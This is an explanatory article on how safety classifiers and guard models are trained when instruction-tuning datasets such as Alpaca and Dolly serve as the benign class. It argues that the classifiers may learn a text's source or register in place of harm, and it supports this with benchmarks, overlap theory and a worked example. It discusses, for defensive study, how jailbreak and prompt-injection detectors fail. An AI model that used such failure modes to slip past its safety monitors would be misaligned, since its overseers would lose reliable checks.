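# Instruction-Tuning Data as the Benign Class in Safety Classifiers

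## Safety classifiers and the two kinds of example they learn from

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or benign. Social platforms run these models on users' posts, and developers of AI assistants run them on users' requests and the assistant's answers. Most safety classifiers learn from examples of harmful and harmless text. The harmful ones, called violation examples, are often texts that broke a platform's content policy. The harmless ones make up the benign class, and developers often take them from instruction-tuning data, which consists of ordinary requests and answers put together to teach a language model to follow instructions.

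Suppose a forum moderator removes the post "@dani_k lol ur pathetic, everyone in this thread is laughing at u. log off and dont come back". The post fits the definition of harassment in *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide for developers: "Content that expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target." The benign example beside it in the training data is "List three uses of baking soda," a request in the style of Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written instructions.

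The two texts differ in more than harm, and their topics are unrelated. An annoyed person wrote the post, which addresses another user by name in front of an audience. It is eighteen words long and mocking in tone, with a user handle, slang, no capitals and a missing apostrophe. A language model wrote the request, along with thousands of others. The request is a single six-word command to an assistant, correctly punctuated and flat in tone, and it mentions nobody.

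A classifier trained on thousands of such pairs can score well by learning any of these differences, because each separates the two classes about as well as harm does. It may then flag a friendly post full of slang and pass a threat written in tidy prose.

### What goes in and what comes out

A classifier gives a text a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the text counts as flagged. Commercial products return more than a single score. According to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), OpenAI's free moderation model accepts text and images and returns one overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. The operator then decides how to respond. OpenAI mentions filtering the content, sending it to a reviewer, or intervening with the account.

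"Harmful" means different things for a user's prompt and a model's response. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) separates prompt moderation, which concerns whether a user's request is unsafe, from response moderation, which concerns whether the answer is unsafe given that request. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful, but a response that refuses it is harmless. Classifiers do not always separate the two, and OpenAI's *Moderation* guide warns developers that a refusal can still be flagged. Some models classify refusal separately. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes WildGuard as detecting malicious intent in the request, safety risks in the response, and whether the model refused.

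A classifier's performance on the same text can depend on whether the text is presented as a user's prompt or as a response. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested four classifiers on scenarios that either complied with or violated a written regulation, first as a prompt and then as a response. All four did better with the scenario as a response. WildGuard's AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, rose from 0.785 to 0.875.

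People write platform posts for each other, with no assistant involved. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. Instruction-tuning data consists of prompts and answers, so a prompt classifier that uses it for benign examples at least compares prompts with prompts, whereas a post classifier compares people's posts with requests to an assistant, as in the baking-soda pair.

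### Encoders, guard models and probes

In the traditional approach, as OpenAI describes it, developers collect thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a written policy and train a classifier on the labels. The policy is not part of the input, so the classifier has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. The safe examples therefore help define harm too, and choosing them carelessly changes what the classifier learns.

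Developers build safety classifiers in three main ways. One is to fine-tune an encoder, such as BERT or its relative DeBERTa. An encoder of this kind is a fairly small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. A final layer converts those numbers into a score, and training adjusts the whole model to fit the labels.

A guard model is a generative language model trained further to give a safety verdict. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, started as the general-purpose model Llama-2-7B. In Lek and colleagues' notation, a guard model estimates p(y | x) by predicting a single word, where x is the prompt, the response or both, and y is either "safe" or "unsafe". They argue that this objective encourages shortcuts, because the model can rely on any feature that separates the two classes in training and ignore the rest of the text. In their worked example, the phrase "credit card details"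 dominated the verdict on a request, and moving the phrase within the sentence could reverse the decision. An operator who sees only the verdict is unlikely to notice this. Of the 18 guard models in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, only three explain their judgements.

A probe is much smaller. It works on activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes a text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, takes the activation vector **h** at the last word-piece of the user's message and fits a logistic regression:

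score = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

Training sets the weights **w** and the constant b, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. In an even simpler version, Sadhu and colleagues average the activations of a few compliant texts, subtract the average for the violating ones, and measure how far a new text lies along the resulting direction. Ten labelled pairs are enough to set the direction for one kind of data. Probes add little computation when the language model is already running, but they require access to its internals. Surface differences between texts can also affect them. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) cites Kale and Vishwanath's finding that probes are sensitive to changes in text length.

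Some newer models take the policy as an input together with the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons from a policy that the developer supplies, so it should depend less on examples. But OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still perform better, and reasoning is slow and expensive at the scale of a platform. The supplied policy also may not affect the verdict. Sadhu and colleagues tested a guard model that takes a written rule and cites the relevant clause. It cited the right clause in 91 to 95 percent of cases, but its verdict barely changed when they replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct. Of the methods they tried, only step-by-step reasoning avoided this problem.

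### Recall, precision, false positives and AUC

Take a made-up test with 1,000 texts, 100 of them harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign texts that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, 80 out of 125, or 64%. Accuracy is 93.5%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would still reach 90%.

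Precision depends on how common harmful texts are. If only one text in a hundred is harmful, the same classifier on 10,000 texts still catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones but now raises 495 false alarms. Its precision drops to about 14%, although its recall and false-positive rate are unchanged.

Recall means little without the false-positive rate, and vice versa. Fomin ran two publicly available encoders on a large collection of attacks and ordinary texts. Both specialize in detecting prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack an AI system. Deepset's encoder caught 99.8% of the malicious texts but also flagged 82.4% of the benign ones. ProtectAI's encoder flagged only 4.2% of the benign texts, but it caught only 8% of the injections hidden in outside documents and none of the plainly harmful requests.

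AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random benign one. If three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two benign ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the harmful text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A classifier can have a high AUC and still perform badly because its threshold is in the wrong place. F1 measures performance at a given threshold by combining precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. In the comparison by Sadhu and colleagues, the guard model Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.908 on regulatory cases but an F1 of 0.158. Because the ranking was already good, resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs was enough to raise F1 to 0.804.

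The false-positive rate and AUC both depend on which benign texts are in the test. Fomin's probe produced false alarms on 0.4% of the texts in Dolly, an instruction dataset, and on 17.4% of the emails in the Enron corpus, with each dataset excluded from training when it was tested. Someone who tested only on Dolly would have expected very few false alarms on office email.

### Same-source and held-out-source tests

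The source of a text is the dataset or process it came from, such as a moderation log or Alpaca. In a same-source test, developers train on part of each dataset and test on the rest. The test texts are new, but they come from the same authors and collection process as the training texts, so any features that identify the source in training also identify it in the test. In a held-out-source test, developers leave one entire dataset out of training and test on it. Researchers usually repeat this until they have tested on every dataset.

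Fomin ran both the same-source and held-out-source tests on 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts. A probe on the language model Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996 in the first test and 0.912 in the second. AUC can only be calculated with texts of both classes, and many of the datasets have only one, so the held-out figure pools the scores from all rounds. The lower AUC means that the chance of a benign text scoring higher than a harmful one rose from 4 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000, roughly a twentyfold increase.

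Sadhu and colleagues found a similar drop with their simpler probe, from an average of 0.849 to 0.728 across eleven datasets. A model that only weighs which words occur in a text also averaged 0.728 on unseen datasets, but the probe did much better on the regulatory cases, scoring 0.783 against the word model's 0.523.

A held-out-source test is harder when the left-out dataset differs more from the training data. Fomin cautions that such a test understates the problem when datasets share a methodology. Leaving out one instruction dataset while training on another is therefore a mild test of the benign class.

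### Four instruction datasets

Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and UltraChat appeared between March and May 2023, when ChatGPT was new and groups outside the large laboratories wanted to train their own assistants. Language models generated two of the four datasets.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) wanted an instruction-following model that academics could afford to study. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate similar ones, producing 52,000 instructions with answers for under $500. Each record has three fields, listed in *Stanford Alpaca* as instruction, input and output. The baking-soda request would be an instruction, and a brief list would be the output. Records are short, averaging 91 tokens (word-pieces) for question and answer together.

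That figure comes from *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced UltraChat to improve on datasets like Alpaca. UltraChat has about 1.5 million dialogues, which average 3.8 turns and 1,467 tokens, sixteen times the length of an Alpaca record. One copy of ChatGPT played the user and another played the assistant. The opening lines include questions about everyday topics and well-known entities, requests for pieces of writing, and tasks on passages from the web. Fixed templates joined each passage to its task, so many dialogues open with a block of web text and a phrase such as "Based on the passage above". Ding and colleagues cut excessive politeness such as "Thank you" to make the simulated users more realistic. The resulting text is very regular, and no person wrote any of the users' turns.

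Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, a dataset intended for businesses to use in building their own models. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), "We're trying to show the model how to behave." The company's dataset card describes just over 15,000 records in eight categories, including brainstorming, summarization and question answering. Databricks told contributors not to use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia. A typical question is "What is the difference between hardwood and softwood?" Some records include a passage from Wikipedia, occasionally with bracketed citation numbers that would hardly ever appear in a harassing post.

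OpenAssistant is the most varied of the four. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 13,500 volunteers for *OpenAssistant Conversations*, who contributed most of its 161,443 messages in 35 languages. They wanted to give the public the kind of human feedback data that only a few laboratories had. Volunteers wrote one message at a time, as either the user or the assistant, so each opening prompt grew into a tree of alternative conversations. These conversations are much shorter than UltraChat's. *ReSURE* (2025) reports an average of 2.34 turns for the English ones with more than one turn. The guidelines called for varied, challenging prompts and polite, helpful, concise assistant replies.

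None of these teams set out to collect examples of harmlessness. OpenAssistant came closest to checking for it, since its volunteers labelled hate speech and sexual content and its moderators deleted messages. The deleted messages scored higher on an automatic toxicity detector than the ones that stayed, so the moderation had some effect. Even so, Köpf and colleagues warn that unsafe content may remain, and in their guidelines they instruct volunteers in the assistant's role to discourage or deny requests for anything illegal. A developer who labels the whole collection benign is likely to mislabel some harmful prompts.

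## How instruction-tuning data came to serve as the benign class

A developer building a safety classifier needs harmless texts as well as harmful ones. Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues point out in *MoJE* (2024) that without a benign class, a detector becomes biased towards classifying prompts as attacks and raises too many false alarms. Their detector looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around an AI model's safety training. They assembled 2,690 jailbreaks, taking three sets from existing collections and generating a fourth with a published attack method. For the benign class, they used 6,994 messages that people had written to GPT-4, 152 role-play prompts, and all 52,002 instructions in Alpaca, about 19 times the number of jailbreaks.

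Collections of attacks seldom come with harmless counterparts, so developers usually have to find the benign class somewhere else. Of the 17 datasets that Fomin used for held-out-source tests, six are entirely malicious, five are entirely benign and only six contain both.

### Why reviewed harmless text is hard to get

A platform's moderation log lists the posts that moderators acted on. Far more posts are not in the log, but nobody has reviewed most of them, so a developer can't assume they are harmless.

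A platform can pay reviewers to label a sample of its own posts, which gives it violations and non-violations from the same users. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) treats moderation as a choice between these two labels under a written policy. Its example input has fields for the account's username, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. A company has good reason not to publish such records, and the benign examples would expose people who had broken no rule.

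Conversations with AI assistants are nearly as hard to obtain. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe real user conversations as mostly proprietary, which leaves researchers with curated datasets that usually differ from real use. They collected a million ChatGPT conversations by offering free access to people who agreed to have their chats recorded. Even developers with private logs may hesitate to send them to an outside moderation service for labelling, which *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) gives as one reason to build moderation models in-house.

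Instruction datasets avoid these problems. They are free to download and contain thousands of examples, and many have licences that allow reuse, which matters to a company that releases a model. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, which documents a prompt-injection detector, sorts the detector's 22 source datasets by licence and names seven of them to meet attribution requirements.

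Instruction data has not been reviewed against the policy that the classifier will enforce. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) breaks down the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, which defines safe content as well as the harmful categories. A further 78 rules set out what each label covers and which exceptions apply. A reviewed benign post might fall under one of those exceptions. But a request for uses of baking soda is harmless under any policy, so a classifier can't learn from it how this particular policy separates safe content from harmful content.

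### Training recipes

Some developers pair one or two instruction datasets with a single collection of harmful requests. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did this to train a classifier, called the gateway, as the first stage of a defence against jailbreaks. The training data were 3,000 examples from Dolly, 3,000 quality-filtered English examples from OpenAssistant, and 4,950 harmful queries from LLM-LAT, a dataset made for training models to resist such queries. The gateway refuses a request outright when it is confident of harm, so benign requests that it confidently misjudges are refused too. When it is confident that a request is benign, a safety-tuned copy of the language model answers, which provides a second defence against attacks the gateway missed. Uncertain cases go through a more careful procedure.

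Fang and colleagues claim that their near-even ratio of 1.2 benign examples per harmful one ensures robustness against false positives. An even ratio keeps a classifier from favouring a label because it is common, but it doesn't address the differences between Dolly and LLM-LAT. They also argue that the gateway has to use safety boundaries the language model already learned, because that model stays frozen while the gateway trains on its activations. But activations also carry information about style and format, and the gateway can use whatever separates the two classes.

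None of this shows that the gateway is confounded. Both of its classes consist of requests to an assistant, so they match better than forum posts and instructions would. But the main evaluation doesn't settle the question. Fang and colleagues tested the gateway on general chat tasks, school mathematics and database queries, and on prohibited requests and several kinds of jailbreak. It reliably separated the ordinary tasks from the openly harmful requests on datasets it had not trained on, which counts in its favour. Still, a gateway that had only learned to recognise ordinary assistant tasks would also let a maths problem through. Harmless questions about poisons or weapons would be a better test.

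Researchers use the same pairing to train probes, sometimes with very few examples. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reproduces a recipe with 100 prompts per class, where some of the benign prompts come from Alpaca.

Other developers blend many datasets. Protect AI's named sources include open-instruct and a set of chatbot instruction prompts. Its detector reached 99.93% accuracy on the company's own evaluation set and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets left out of training. Recall barely changed, from 99.94% to 99.74%, but precision fell from 99.92% to 91.59%. These figures imply about 950 errors on the 20,000 prompts, about 920 of them false alarms, so the detector flagged roughly 9% of the benign prompts in that set.

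To its credit, Protect AI ran the test on new datasets and published the lower number. A drop would be expected if the detector had partly learned to recognise its benign sources. It isn't proof, because the new datasets, which Protect AI does not name, may have been harder or worse labelled.

Blending helps more when the same dataset supplies both labels, because the classifier then can't infer the label from the dataset's style. *InjecGuard* (2024), another prompt-injection detector, takes benign examples from 14 open datasets and malicious examples from 12, with six datasets supplying both. The other eight benign sources, including Alpaca and UltraChat, supply only benign examples. *SALLIE* (2026) separates its training sources more sharply, with about 45,000 benign examples from instruction and image-question datasets and 20,000 malicious ones from attack benchmarks.

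*PromptShield* (2025) comes closer to a matched comparison. It includes Alpaca and Dolly in its benign class and also plants injections in items from both datasets, so each source appears under both labels. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) goes further by keeping the text identical across the two labels and changing only the policy clause.

An easier improvement is to add harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as those collected in OR-Bench. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) combines 200 of these with 300 prompts from Dolly and 300 from Alpaca, against 800 harmful prompts. However, it includes only OR-Bench prompts that the language model had not directly refused, on the grounds that a detector working from the model's internals can't classify a prompt as benign when the model itself treats it as harmful. That may be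 true, but the selection also removes the prompts most likely to cause false alarms.

### Test recipes

Instruction data is just as common in tests, where it can make the false-positive rate look better than it would be in use. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, studied the inner workings of a Protect AI detector on about 34,000 test prompts, nearly 63% of which came from Alpaca, OpenOrca, UltraChat and open-instruct. They checked the labels by having four language models judge the prompts again. But open-instruct and one of the test's jailbreak datasets also appear in their list of the detector's training data, so the test and training data share some sources even though different people assembled them.

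Such overlaps are easy to create because developers keep choosing from the same few public datasets. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates the detector trained on Dolly, Alpaca and OR-Bench, leaves out any Dolly prompt that the detector already holds as a reference, but the remaining Dolly prompts still come from the same Databricks employees. The evaluation also includes WildChat and ToxicChat as stand-ins for real traffic and OR-Bench for difficult cases, so readers can compare the Dolly results with results on less tidy prompts.

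Some tests use tidy text other than instruction-tuning data. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) built a defence that inserts punctuation into prompts to disrupt jailbreaks. Although it is not a classifier, it can also harm ordinary use, so they measured its effect on short, single-turn benign questions. They also used 552 benign examples based on Quora to check their automatic judge against human ratings. The quality of benign answers dropped only from 8.62 to 8.35 out of 10, though the result might differ for long or messy requests.

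Shire and Kim (2026) tested for the problem directly in *PIDS-Bench*. Their main collection has 16,637 benign prompts, including 7,952 from Alpaca, 4,961 from a chatbot instruction set, 1,317 from OpenAssistant and 576 from Dolly. The rest come from templates. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased every benign prompt, so none keeps its original wording, but the paraphrasing may have given them a common style.

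A detector could reach an F1 above 0.98 on held-out prompts from this collection. The same detector flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts that Shire and Kim had drawn from other public datasets. They chose those prompts to provoke false alarms, so this rate is not an estimate for everyday traffic. Wording that resembled an injection explained most of the false alarms, and the source dataset had a smaller, separate effect.

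### Platform posts against instruction data

Few published recipes pair platform violations with instruction data, as in the example of the forum insult and the baking-soda request. Most documented cases pair harmful requests with harmless ones. The closest exception is GuardSet, which Huang, Zhuang and colleagues assembled to train a guard model (*Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, 2026). Its harmful examples include 10,000 rows from toxi-text-3M, a collection of toxic text. Its harmless examples include 5,000 each from Alpaca, UltraChat, Self-Instruct and Natural Instructions, along with exam questions and maths problems. Most of the harmful examples are still requests to an assistant, including 70,000 from one jailbreak collection. Of the roughly 50 datasets in the training list, only the TrustGen family supplies both harmful and harmless examples.

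Huang and colleagues took two steps that should weaken the link between source and label. They added about 9,200 harmless examples altered to imitate natural noise, such as typos and slang, so that careless writing would not appear only in harmful examples. They also required the second stage of training, which rewarded the model for correct verdicts, to use harmless datasets that the model had not seen in the first. When the harmless examples resembled those of the first stage, the model earned nearly perfect rewards but then did worse on harmless test prompts, which suggests that familiarity with the harmless sources had inflated the training scores. The finished model correctly classified 95% of harmless and 86% of harmful examples on a test drawn partly from datasets absent from training.

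Many developers disclose little, so the small number of documented cases is weak evidence about how common the pairing is. Protect AI doesn't name 15 of the 22 source datasets for its detector. Shire and Kim say that the model cards for this detector and for DeBERTa-PI report results on private test sets that outsiders can't verify. No one appears to have published a count of released guard models whose training data is withheld.

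### How harmless is the instruction data?

Developers generally presume that instruction data is harmless. Zhao and colleagues measured how harmless it is by running OpenAI's moderation model on six datasets. ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from public sites where people try and compare models.

| Dataset | User messages flagged | Assistant messages flagged |
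|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Dolly | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| ShareGPT | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| OpenAssistant | 0.53% | 0.45% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (sample of 1,000) | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |

The presumption that instruction-tuning data is benign holds well for Alpaca and Dolly. At the rate found in OpenAssistant, 3,000 user messages would include about 16 flagged ones, or fewer if the developer filtered them first, as Fang and colleagues did. The same number of WildChat messages would include about 180 flagged ones, and a developer who labelled the whole sample benign would train the classifier to let messages like those through.

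These rates are probably too low. Zhao and colleagues ran a second detector, Detoxify, on WildChat. At least one of the two detectors flagged 10.46% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. The researchers checked messages that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* likewise reports many potentially harmful conversations that OpenAI's model had not flagged, and uses 110 such messages, picked by hand, to test other moderation models.

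LMSYS-Chat-1M also does not represent ordinary use well. Its users were often testing the models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that its sessions tend to begin with adversarial and explicit prompts.

Curated collections also contain harmful items. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) reports that a search with Llama Guard found explicit sexual material, insults aimed at religions, references to drug abuse and jailbreak prompts in the instruction data behind two models that handle images and text. Datasets compiled from other datasets can be worse than their sources. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), the security company HiddenLayer reviews public datasets for testing prompt-injection detectors and advises against one with 535,000 rows, partly because the half labelled benign is not consistently benign.

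A flag can also be wrong, or reflect a policy that the developer doesn't share. In *Fixing It in Post* (2025), Llama Guard 2 flagged 2.6% of Tulu and 0.9% of SmolTalk, two large instruction collections. One flagged Tulu answer gives medical advice, which Llama Guard 2 classifies as unsafe specialized advice, but a developer of a health assistant would probably want that answer in the benign class.

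This complicates the obvious remedy of screening the data before use. *Gradient Cuff* (2024), a jailbreak detector, draws its benign set from real questions to chatbots. Its developers removed everything already flagged as toxic, then dropped very short entries and anything that wasn't an instruction, so that the remaining questions would resemble the malicious ones in form. Removing flagged questions makes the benign labels more reliable, but it also discards harmless questions that a moderation model mistakes for harmful. Alpaca and Dolly have hardly any flagged messages to begin with, so their labels are reliable, but they also contain few of the borderline texts that are most useful for training a classifier.

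## Why a classifier can learn the source instead of the harm

A developer who takes violations from a forum's moderation log and benign examples from Alpaca can label the whole training set without reading it, by marking everything from the log as harmful and everything from Alpaca as benign. A classifier can learn the same rule when the wording of a text reveals its source.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, describe this kind of dataset with a causal graph. With S for the source, X for the text and Y for the label, the graph is:

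X ← S → Y

The source of a text affects both how it is written and how often it is labeled "harmful", so features such as missing capitals correlate with the label even though they have nothing to do with harm. A developer wants the classifier to use the features that come from the harm itself.

The chance that a text x is harmful then has two parts:

P(Y = harmful | x) = Σₛ P(Y = harmful | S = s) · P(S = s | x)

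The second factor is how strongly the wording points to each source, and the first is how often texts from that source are harmful. Tan and colleagues derive this for the features of a text that don't depend on its label. When each source holds only one class, the equation applies to the whole text, because nothing else about a text can change the label once the source is fixed. The first factor is then 1 for the moderation log and 0 for Alpaca, which leaves:

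P(Y = harmful | x) = P(S = log | x)

So on this training set, the best possible harm classifier is also the best possible source classifier. Fomin makes the same point about prompt-attack benchmarks. When a dataset has only one class, any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. Such features are easy to find, and a classifier trained to identify a prompt's source dataset was right 96.6% of the time.

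### Texts that neither source contains

The two rules come apart on texts that the training set lacks:

| | Harassing | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Forum register | "@dani_k lol ur pathetic, everyone in this thread is laughing at u" (in the log) | "@dani_k lol ur amazing, cant believe u won" (in neither source) |
| Assistant register | "Write a message telling Dani that everyone in the thread despises her." (in neither source) | "List three uses of baking soda." (in Alpaca) |

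A rule that detects harassment and a rule that detects forum posts would label every example in the log and in Alpaca the same way. Both would also get a perfect score on a test set drawn from those two sources.

More data from the same sources doesn't help, because the additional removed posts and instructions fall into the same two cells. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, make the general point that systematic biases persist even in very large and varied datasets. The rare text that lands in an empty cell, such as a harmful request in an instruction collection, can make the problem worse because it gets the wrong label.

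Statisticians call the missing property overlap, or positivity. The term comes from studies that compare treated and untreated patients, where overlap means that every kind of patient has some chance of being in either group. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, work with a strict version. If e(x) is the chance that a case with features x belongs to the first group, strict overlap requires

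η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η

for some fixed η above zero. The best guess about any one case is then right with probability at most 1 − η, so no classifier can identify the group more accurately than that. The limit also works in reverse. If some classifier can tell log posts from Alpaca instructions 99.9% of the time, η is at most 0.001.

When the harmful and harmless classes do not overlap in length, format and register, the data provide no way to separate the effects of those features from the effect of harm. Separation between the classes is not a fault in itself, since harmful and harmless texts should be distinguishable.

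This limit is a property of the sources, so sampling more examples from them doesn't change it. It depends on how many features the classifier receives, and more features make overlap harder to satisfy because weak clues can be combined. For example, a majority vote of 25 independent clues that each point to the right source 70% of the time will identify it about 98% of the time. A language model's activations contain far more than 25 clues about how someone wrote a text.

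Medical imaging has a close parallel. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained detectors on chest X-rays, taking positive images from one collection and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar training set with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. Their model did well on held-back images but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, partly because the small marker that shows which side of the body is which differed in style between the collections. Giving an image the marker style more common among positives raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

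DeGrave and colleagues add that a popular remedy fails when each class comes from a different source. Training a model so that its internal features carry no information about the source would also remove all information about the label. Choosing more similar sources was not enough on its own. A model trained on a second dataset, with both classes from one region of Spain, also did well on held-back images from that dataset and poorly on images from elsewhere. The same may be true of training sets that pair harmful requests with ordinary ones.

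### Why training favours the easier feature

Missing overlap allows a classifier to learn the source but doesn't force it to. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes appeared elsewhere. This happens partly because the usual training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

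Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strongly networks can prefer simple features. They built datasets in which a single threshold on a simple feature separates the classes, while a complex feature needs several thresholds because the classes alternate in bands. In one test, one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simple one. Scrambling all the complex features left the predictions unchanged, while scrambling the simple one reduced accuracy to chance.

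The networks still relied on the simple feature when doing so lowered their accuracy. Shah and colleagues made that feature only 95% predictive and kept the complex ones perfectly predictive. The networks then scored about 95% on new data, although they reached 100% when the simple feature was removed. In an image version of the test, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a vehicle, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, even though one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles.

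In safety data, register plausibly corresponds to the digit and harm to the vehicle. The first word is often enough to identify an Alpaca instruction, while identifying harassment depends on what the words mean and whom they address. But none of these experiments used safety data, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings extend beyond their own datasets. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that the early demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They established the bias more rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than any guard model.

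Most safety classifiers also start from a pretrained language model, which may already represent harm in an easily usable form. That could weaken the preference for register, but pretraining does not guarantee it. Geirhos and colleagues cite a test of reasoning about arguments on which BERT did better than chance by relying on words such as "not".

Probes differ somewhat because they are linear. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it (its availability). Deep networks sometimes relied on an available feature over a more reliable one, while linear models showed little of this bias. This is mildly encouraging for probes, but a probe works on the activations of a deep network, so what it can easily extract depends on that network. In the X-ray study, a logistic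 regression on a network's features generalized no better than the full network.

Which rule a classifier learns can also depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that differed only in details such as the random seed. The models scored about equally on test data from the same source as the training data, but behaved differently on tests designed to expose shortcuts. The researchers connect this difference to a lack of positivity, meaning the training data don't contain enough information to choose between the rules a model could learn. A developer who retrains a safety classifier with a new seed could therefore get the same test score but a different pattern of errors.

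### A worked example

So far, we have assumed that harm and source each predict the label perfectly. Real signs of harm are less reliable, so using the source as well improves a classifier's score, whether or not the source is simpler to learn.

Suppose a training set is half violations and half benign examples, and a classifier has only two input features. One is whether the text contains a harm cue, such as an insult or a threat. The other is whether it is a command, like most Alpaca instructions.

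| | Violations | Benign examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a harm cue | 80% | 5% |
| Is a command | 10% | 90% |

If the two features are independent within each class, the most accurate classifier is naive Bayes, which multiplies likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is a feature's frequency among violations divided by its frequency among benign examples. A harm cue has a ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16, and its absence has a ratio of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. A command has a ratio of 0.10/0.90 = 1/9, and any other form has a ratio of 9. Because the classes are equally common, the classifier flags a text when the product is greater than 1.

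| Text | Product of ratios | Chance of harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm cue, not a command | 16 × 9 = 144 | 99.3% | Flag |
| No harm cue, not a command | 0.21 × 9 = 1.89 | 65.5% | Flag |
| Harm cue, command | 16 × 1/9 = 1.78 | 64.0% | Flag |
| No harm cue, command | 0.21 × 1/9 = 0.023 | 2.3% | Pass |

The classifier flags "Does baking soda go off?" because it is a question rather than a command, even though it contains no harm cue. It gives the question a slightly higher score than a command that contains a harm cue.

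On same-source data, this classifier misses only violations that are commands without a harm cue. These make up 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of violations, so its recall is 98%. It passes 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of benign examples, so its false-positive rate is 14.5%. Its accuracy is the average of 98% and 85.5%, or 91.75%. A classifier that used the harm cue alone would have 80% recall, a 5% false-positive rate and 87.5% accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick the two-feature version. The accuracy figure doesn't show that this version flags every benign text that isn't a command but only 5% of benign commands.

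Now suppose that when the classifier is deployed, half the texts in each class are commands and the harm cue is as common as before. The classifier then misses 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% of violations and passes only 0.95 × 0.50 = 47.5% of benign texts.

| | Two features | Harm cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same-source recall | 98% | 80% |
| Same-source false-positive rate | 14.5% | 5% |
| Same-source accuracy | 91.75% | 87.5% |
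| Recall in use | 90% | 80% |
| False-positive rate in use | 52.5% | 5% |
| Accuracy in use, balanced classes | 68.75% | 87.5% |
| Precision in use, 1% violations | 1.7% | 13.9% |

With violations that rare, the two-feature classifier raises about 5,200 false alarms in 10,000 texts, against 495 for the harm cue alone.

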